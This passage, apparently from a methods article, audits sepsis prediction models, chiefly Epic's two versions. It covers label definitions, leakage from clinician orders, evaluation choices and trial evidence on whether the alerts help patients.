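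Adebamowo and colleagues propose three responses to a bad answer on the checklist, depending on how serious the problem is. If the data can support a narrower claim than the developers make, the reviewer should restrict the claim. If better documentation would resolve the doubt, the reviewer can accept the work on condition that the developers supply it. If a clinical claim rests on data already known to fail in the patients concerned, and narrowing the claim wouldn't help, the reviewer should reject it. Whoever proposes the use must justify it. To limit the work, all ten prompts apply only to studies that make claims about subgroups, equity, public health, clinical use or transfer to new settings. Only the last prompt, on whether the paper claims more than the weakest part of its evidence can support, applies to other studies.

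The developers of the hypothetical heart-failure model could still publish it as a model that predicts diagnoses, because it predicts them accurately. Under these rules, a reviewer would strike out any claim that it finds undetected heart failure in older women. A hospital committee could approve it for planning how many cardiology appointments to offer, but refuse to use it to decide who gets an ultrasound until the developers had trained it on a better label.

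## A worked diagnosis of sepsis prediction models

Sepsis is a reaction to infection so severe that it damages the patient's organs. It contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals, and doctors can miss it because its early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, have many other causes. The main treatments are antibiotics and intravenous fluids. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. However, *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, a study of 34,087 patients, found that giving antibiotics within the guidelines' fixed time limits may not improve short-term survival for many people with suspected sepsis.

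The clinical goal of a sepsis warning is to help staff treat patients sooner than they otherwise would. The models discussed here only estimate who has sepsis or will soon develop it, whereas the AI Clinician recommends doses.

The Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with Epic's electronic record software, is the most widely studied sepsis prediction model. The first version, released in 2018, is a logistic regression that adds up about 50 weighted inputs, including laboratory results, vital signs and medication orders, to produce a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. The second version, from 2022, combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version and more than 100 still had the first.

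### How records date the start of sepsis

No single test detects sepsis, so researchers usually work out the label from patient records. The most common definition, Sepsis-3, requires both suspected infection and organ dysfunction. Suspected infection appears in the records as antibiotics together with a culture, an attempt to grow microbes from blood or another body fluid. Organ dysfunction usually means a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades six organ systems from measurements such as creatinine and blood pressure.

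The first condition depends on what staff do, so the label has the same weakness as one that counts untested patients as negative. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) that their labels leave out anyone whose sepsis was never treated.

Researchers also date the onset of sepsis differently. Dutta and colleagues use the time of the first culture or antibiotic, while Wong and colleagues use the time when the patient first meets all the criteria. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) compared three slightly different interpretations of onset time in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* and found that models' results changed with the interpretation.

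The first step in the audit is to write down the declared target, which differs between the two versions of Epic's model. Epic trained the second version to predict Sepsis-3. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the developers of the first version dated sepsis from when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan researcher, objected that "we know that clinicians miss sepsis".

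### The symptom at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) gave the first evidence of a problem. It evaluated the first version's scores for 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the scores from before its onset had an AUROC of 0.63.

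The hospital's threshold was a score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggests. At that threshold the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. About one alert in eight was correct. Many of the 843 correct alerts were of little use because the patient was already getting timely antibiotics. Only 183 were for patients who were not, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one patient whose treatment was late.

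Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the first version of Epic's sepsis model, covering 922,754 patients or stays, and found an AUROC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. Results varied a great deal between hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

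Epic has blamed some poor results on the choice of threshold. It told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, that a later study of the alerts' timeliness had used a threshold several points higher than most of its customers do. A lower threshold would give earlier alerts and catch more cases, but also cause more false alarms. The choice of threshold can't explain a low AUROC, however, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

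### Inputs that record a doctor's suspicion

The audit turns next to the inputs. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, asked whether the first version was detecting sepsis or detecting that doctors had begun to suspect it. They had scores for 77,582 stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each stay they took the highest score before a given moment, then moved that moment earlier:

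| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% |
| Before an order for a blood culture | 0.53 | 5.9% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which measures a substance that builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen. In 85% of stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Before any such order (last row), 5% of alerts were right, about the same as the 4.9% of all stays that involved sepsis, so an alert at that stage gave staff almost no information.

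An invented example shows how an order can reveal the diagnosis. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis. Doctors suspect sepsis in 100 patients and order a culture for each, and 40 of those 100 have it. A model whose only input is whether a culture was ordered gets a high AUROC, 0.87, just by repeating the doctors' suspicion. Before doctors order any cultures, the input is the same for every patient and the AUROC is 0.5.

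Epic's model has many other inputs, so orders can't be the whole explanation. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using orders. When they excluded the models' scores from after the first sign of treatment, the comparison model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 and Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The comparison model lost 0.09 even without leaked suspicion, probably because less information was available and the patients were not yet as visibly ill. Epic's model lost a further 0.06, which may reflect its reliance on orders, but the two models differ in so many ways that this is only a rough estimate.

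Using each patient's highest score also tends to rank patients with more scores higher. A septic patient whose scores stop at the first order has few, while a patient who never develops sepsis may have days of them. This could be why the AUROC fell slightly below chance.

The model's reliance on culture orders comes from a misspecified objective rather than a data fault. The orders were real, staff entered them correctly, and they existed when the model made its predictions. Representative data would break a shortcut such as predicting disease from the hospital that took an X-ray, but it would not break the link between culture orders and sepsis, because doctors at every hospital order cultures when they suspect sepsis. A culture order is an excellent predictor if the declared target is sepsis as clinicians recognise it, but the hospital wanted to know about sepsis its doctors had not yet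 noticed.

### Inputs that define the label

The Sepsis-3 label comes from a rule applied to measurements. If those measurements are also inputs, the model can learn the rule instead of what comes before sepsis. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023) developed a procedure for detecting this in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*.

It uses generalised additive models, which draw a separate curve for each input and add the curves together, so that anyone can see what each input contributes. The procedure has two steps:

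1. Choose the inputs most strongly correlated with the label. Fit models to different combinations of them, and find the simplest one that fits best.
2. Fit a model to all the chosen inputs, then fit it again without the ones from the winning combination. If the other inputs matter only when those are absent, the winning inputs define the label.

Hagmann and colleagues first tried this on the liver part of the SOFA score, which depends only on bilirubin. A model using four other blood measurements accounted for 26% of the variation in the score. Adding bilirubin raised this to 100%, and the curves for the other four measurements went flat. The bilirubin curve had steps at exactly the thresholds in the scoring table.

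They then tested the Sepsis-3 label, using records of 620 surgical intensive care patients in Mannheim. Five inputs, including the SOFA score itself, accounted for 6% of the variation. Adding "suspected infection" raised that to 98%, and the other curves went flat again. The SOFA score is half of the definition, but it contributed nothing because nearly all of these patients were ill enough to have organ dysfunction. Only 522 of the 28,122 observations with an infection had a SOFA score below 2, so in this unit the label mostly showed whether a patient had received antibiotics and had a culture taken.

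The procedure also works on a trained model whose training data is unavailable. The auditor runs the model on test patients and treats its predictions as the labels. Hagmann and colleagues did this with a neural network that predicted the liver score from 43 inputs with 97% accuracy. A curve using bilirubin alone reproduced its predictions almost perfectly. When they withheld bilirubin, the network predicted a score of 0 nearly every time, and its accuracy fell to 76%, about the same as always guessing 0.

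These experiments reconstruct a patient's present status. A model that predicts sepsis hours ahead can copy only part of the rule, because some of the measurements don't exist yet. Once a doctor has ordered a culture and antibiotics, the patient has met one of the two conditions, and the model only has to predict whether her organ function will get worse. Hagmann and colleagues did not test Epic's model, but a hospital could test it using only its inputs and scores.

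### A target that arrives too late

Even a model that predicted Sepsis-3 perfectly might warn clinicians too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) asked 153 clinicians at three medical centres when they would start antibiotics, using short written accounts of eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians would have started them 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset (95% interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

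Developers often move the label earlier so that the model will alert before the onset. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* describes the data for a well-known 2019 competition, where the label turns positive six hours before the recorded onset. A model that reproduced this label exactly would raise its alert an hour after the surveyed clinicians would have started treatment, on average.

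This is direct evidence of a target gap, because better records would not move the onset to the time when clinicians want to act. The sample is small, though, and all eight patients had sepsis. Clinicians who are quick to treat these patients might be just as quick to give antibiotics to people who don't need them. Doctors at the bedside also appear to act later than those reading a written case. At Michigan, the median antibiotic order came only 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria. The definitions and hospitals differ, but if doctors do act later than they would recommend, an early warning could help.

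### One model, three definitions

Dutta and colleagues tested how much a model's measured performance depends on the definition of sepsis. At nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, they ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model without showing its scores to staff. They had trained it on local patients using the Sepsis-3 definition. They evaluated its scores for 198,494 hospital visits against Sepsis-3 and two other definitions. SEP-1, which US hospitals use for quality reporting, requires signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event, which public health officials use for surveillance, requires a culture, sustained antibiotics and organ dysfunction.

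| Definition | Visits with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 0.89 | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 0.94 | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 0.85 | 1.4 hours |

The number of cases varies by a factor of 2.5 across the three definitions. The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, which it wasn't trained to predict. It performs better under definitions that date the onset later, perhaps because more signs of illness are available to it by then. Three definitions are too few to establish this, and they pick out different patients. But a supplier could improve a model's published results by choosing a definition with a late onset, without making its warnings any earlier.

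All three AUROCs are far above the first version's 0.62, and the second version also does better on Kamran's test. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues examined 227,091 visits at four health systems. The second version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when they excluded scores generated after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. On the same patients, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

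Dutta and colleagues likewise report no significant loss before treatment, but their evidence is weaker than it sounds. Their Sepsis-3 clock already starts at the first culture or antibiotic, so excluding scores from after those orders could hardly change the result. When they excluded scores from after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

The four health systems were showing staff the second version's alerts during the study. An alert could have prompted a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that count towards Sepsis-3, creating a feedback loop. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. Two findings suggest the effect was small. The share of patients with sepsis didn't change after the second version was introduced, and Dutta's silent test, in which staff saw no alerts, produced a similar AUROC.

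### Who the model is compared on

The high figures are partly due to the mix of patients. In Dutta's study, 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and almost none of those patients had sepsis. A model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with a failing kidney. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom a warning matters more, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all visits.

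Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a larger drop. They tested the second version silently on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. It had an AUROC of 0.86 when judged in the usual way, by each patient's highest score. This method uses hindsight, because it takes a septic patient's scores from the eight hours before onset, which nobody on the ward can identify in advance, and everyone else's from the whole stay.

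They therefore checked at every hour of each stay whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six in the usual analysis. If staff muted alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals allow, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later, correct ones.

These hospitals used Epic's general version without local training, which may explain part of the result. Dutta's team found that a locally trained version had an AUROC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours of each score. Both studies can be right, since they also calculated AUROC differently, but a hospital shouldn't expect the published 0.86 or 0.89 to describe what its nurses will experience.

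Performance differed little by race but greatly by age. In Tuttle's study, the AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69, who accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases. The model raised an alert for about a third of the older patients who never developed sepsis.

### What happened when hospitals used the alerts

None of these tests shows whether the alerts help patients. The best evidence that Epic's model has on this question comes from MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned emergency patients to standard care or to care in which a warning from the model's first version appeared in the record and a pharmacist received an automatic message.

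*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that among the 598 patients with sepsis, the median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warnings and 3.0 hours without. Over 28 days, patients in the warning group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the group without warnings. Hospital Healthcare reports that neither deaths in hospital nor length of stay differed significantly.

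The trial was too small to determine whether deaths changed. Suppose 10% of septic patients die and each hour saved lowers that risk by 4%, taking the 4% figure at face value. Saving 0.7 hours would reduce mortality from 10% to 9.72%. A trial would need roughly 180,000 septic patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Epic used the trial to answer its critics. In Siwicki's interview, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Emily Barey of Epic said that MetroHealth's patients received antibiotics almost an hour faster, had shorter stays and lived longer. The first claim is roughly right, but the trial didn't establish the other two. She also cited customers' reports of a 20.6% fall in sepsis mortality. Epic also disputes that the model is secret. It told Fierce Healthcare, in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan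 Medicine patients*, that administrators can see the full formula and its inputs.

A fall in sepsis mortality is hard to interpret if the hospital is also diagnosing more sepsis. Suppose 20 of 100 septic patients die. The alerts then lead doctors to diagnose another 25 patients with mild sepsis, all of whom would have recovered anyway. Mortality falls from 20% to 16%, even though the alerts saved no lives. Dutta and colleagues raise this concern about a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues, which found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts based on Epic's model.

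A 2026 preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, avoids the problem by counting deaths among all inpatients. It compares 14,254 hospital stays in the four months after staff could see the scores with a forecast based on 86,884 earlier stays. Mortality was 1.21%, compared with a forecast of 1.82% without the model. Antibiotic use was also lower than forecast, at 43.5% rather than 47.0%.

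That difference in mortality amounts to about 87 deaths, or a third of those expected. Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths, so the model would have had to prevent nearly every death involving sepsis to account for the difference alone. More likely, something else also changed or the forecast was too high. The study had no comparison wards, and its four months ran from late August to December, while the earlier period covered more than a year.

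The review also describes a cluster-randomised trial in a Thai hospital, where an alert increased the share of septic patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, though the median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes. In another study it describes, TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals. Among the 6,877 patients analysed, all flagged before they received antibiotics, a clinician's confirmation of the alert was associated with lower mortality. But clinicians may confirm alerts more readily when a case is clear-cut or the ward is well staffed, and those patients might have done better anyway.

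Other results are disappointing. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which Epic's model did not shorten the time to antibiotics. *The Ramathibodi early warning score as a sepsis screening tool* reports that after a hospital introduced a screening score, more patients received antibiotics within an hour, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers compared similar patients.

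### How a weak early predictor could still help

The MetroHealth result could be consistent with Kamran's finding that the first version was no better than chance before treatment began, because a warning can help even after a doctor suspects sepsis. Among Michigan's stays with sepsis, lactate was the first order in 47% and antibiotics in only 24%, so there was often a delay between suspicion and treatment. At MetroHealth, patients without the warnings waited a median of three hours for antibiotics. During that time, a warning based only on the doctor's suspicion can still prompt a busy team to act on it, or a pharmacist to prepare the drug.

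Kamran's test discards every score after the first order, so it is a good test of whether the model offers new information but not of whether it speeds up treatment.

A model can also be worth using for the few patients it catches. The 183 late-treated patients at Michigan were only 7% of those with sepsis. If a nurse needed five minutes to check each alert, finding one of them would take about three hours. A hospital might accept that workload if earlier treatment often saved such patients, but not if staff began to ignore the alerts.

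The model may also have contributed very little at MetroHealth, with most of the benefit coming from the pharmacist's message. Barey called the warning system "only the first step" and also credited people and process. The trial tested the whole package, so it can't show how much of the benefit depended on accurate predictions.

### The verdict

The three parts of the error cannot be given in percentage points because the studies use too many different labels, but the studies support a rough judgement of each.

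| Part of the error | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | Unclear, because outside studies judged it on labels it wasn't trained to predict | Good overall after local training, but weaker for older and admitted patients |
| Recording | Probably small if the target is sepsis that clinicians recognise | Unknown, because sepsis that nobody suspects counts as no sepsis |
| Target gap | Large, since the hospital wants a warning before clinicians recognise it | Probably several hours, judging by the clinician survey |

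The first version's alerts were late mainly because its objective was misspecified. With perfect records of when doctors recognised sepsis, a model would learn to predict that moment more accurately but would still add little to what the doctors knew. The second version's late alerts probably have the same cause, but this diagnosis is less certain because it rests on eight cases.

The false alarms are harder to assign to either kind of failure. Some come from a poor fit, which local training can reduce. Others may be unavoidable noise, which neither better labels nor a new target would remove. Sepsis is also rare enough for small error rates to produce many false alarms. If 3.3% of patients have sepsis, and a model catches 62% of them and wrongly flags 12% of the rest, about one in seven alarms will be correct.

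Epic changed the type of model and the training data along with the target, so the improvement from the first version to the second can't be attributed to the new target alone, as the diagnostic table would require. A cleaner experiment would change only the target, as the healthcare-cost experiment did. It would train one copy of the model on the Sepsis-3 onset and another on the time when a panel of clinicians would have started treatment. The panel would have to review hundreds of cases, including patients who turned out not to have sepsis.

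To measure the recording error, reviewers must look for sepsis among patients who had neither a culture nor antibiotics. If one in 500 of the patients whom Dutta's team counted as free of sepsis actually had it, the records would have missed about 385 people, or 6% of all cases. A random sample of 1,000 charts would include only about two of them, so reviewers should sample more heavily from patients with unexplained organ dysfunction and weight the results to correct for this.

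Finally, a trial could separate the model's contribution from the pharmacist's. Both groups would have the same pharmacist and the same kind of message. The model would trigger the message in one group, and a simple rule, such as a culture order with no antibiotics an hour later, would trigger it in the other. If patients did equally well in both groups, the hospital could keep the pharmacist and do without the model.
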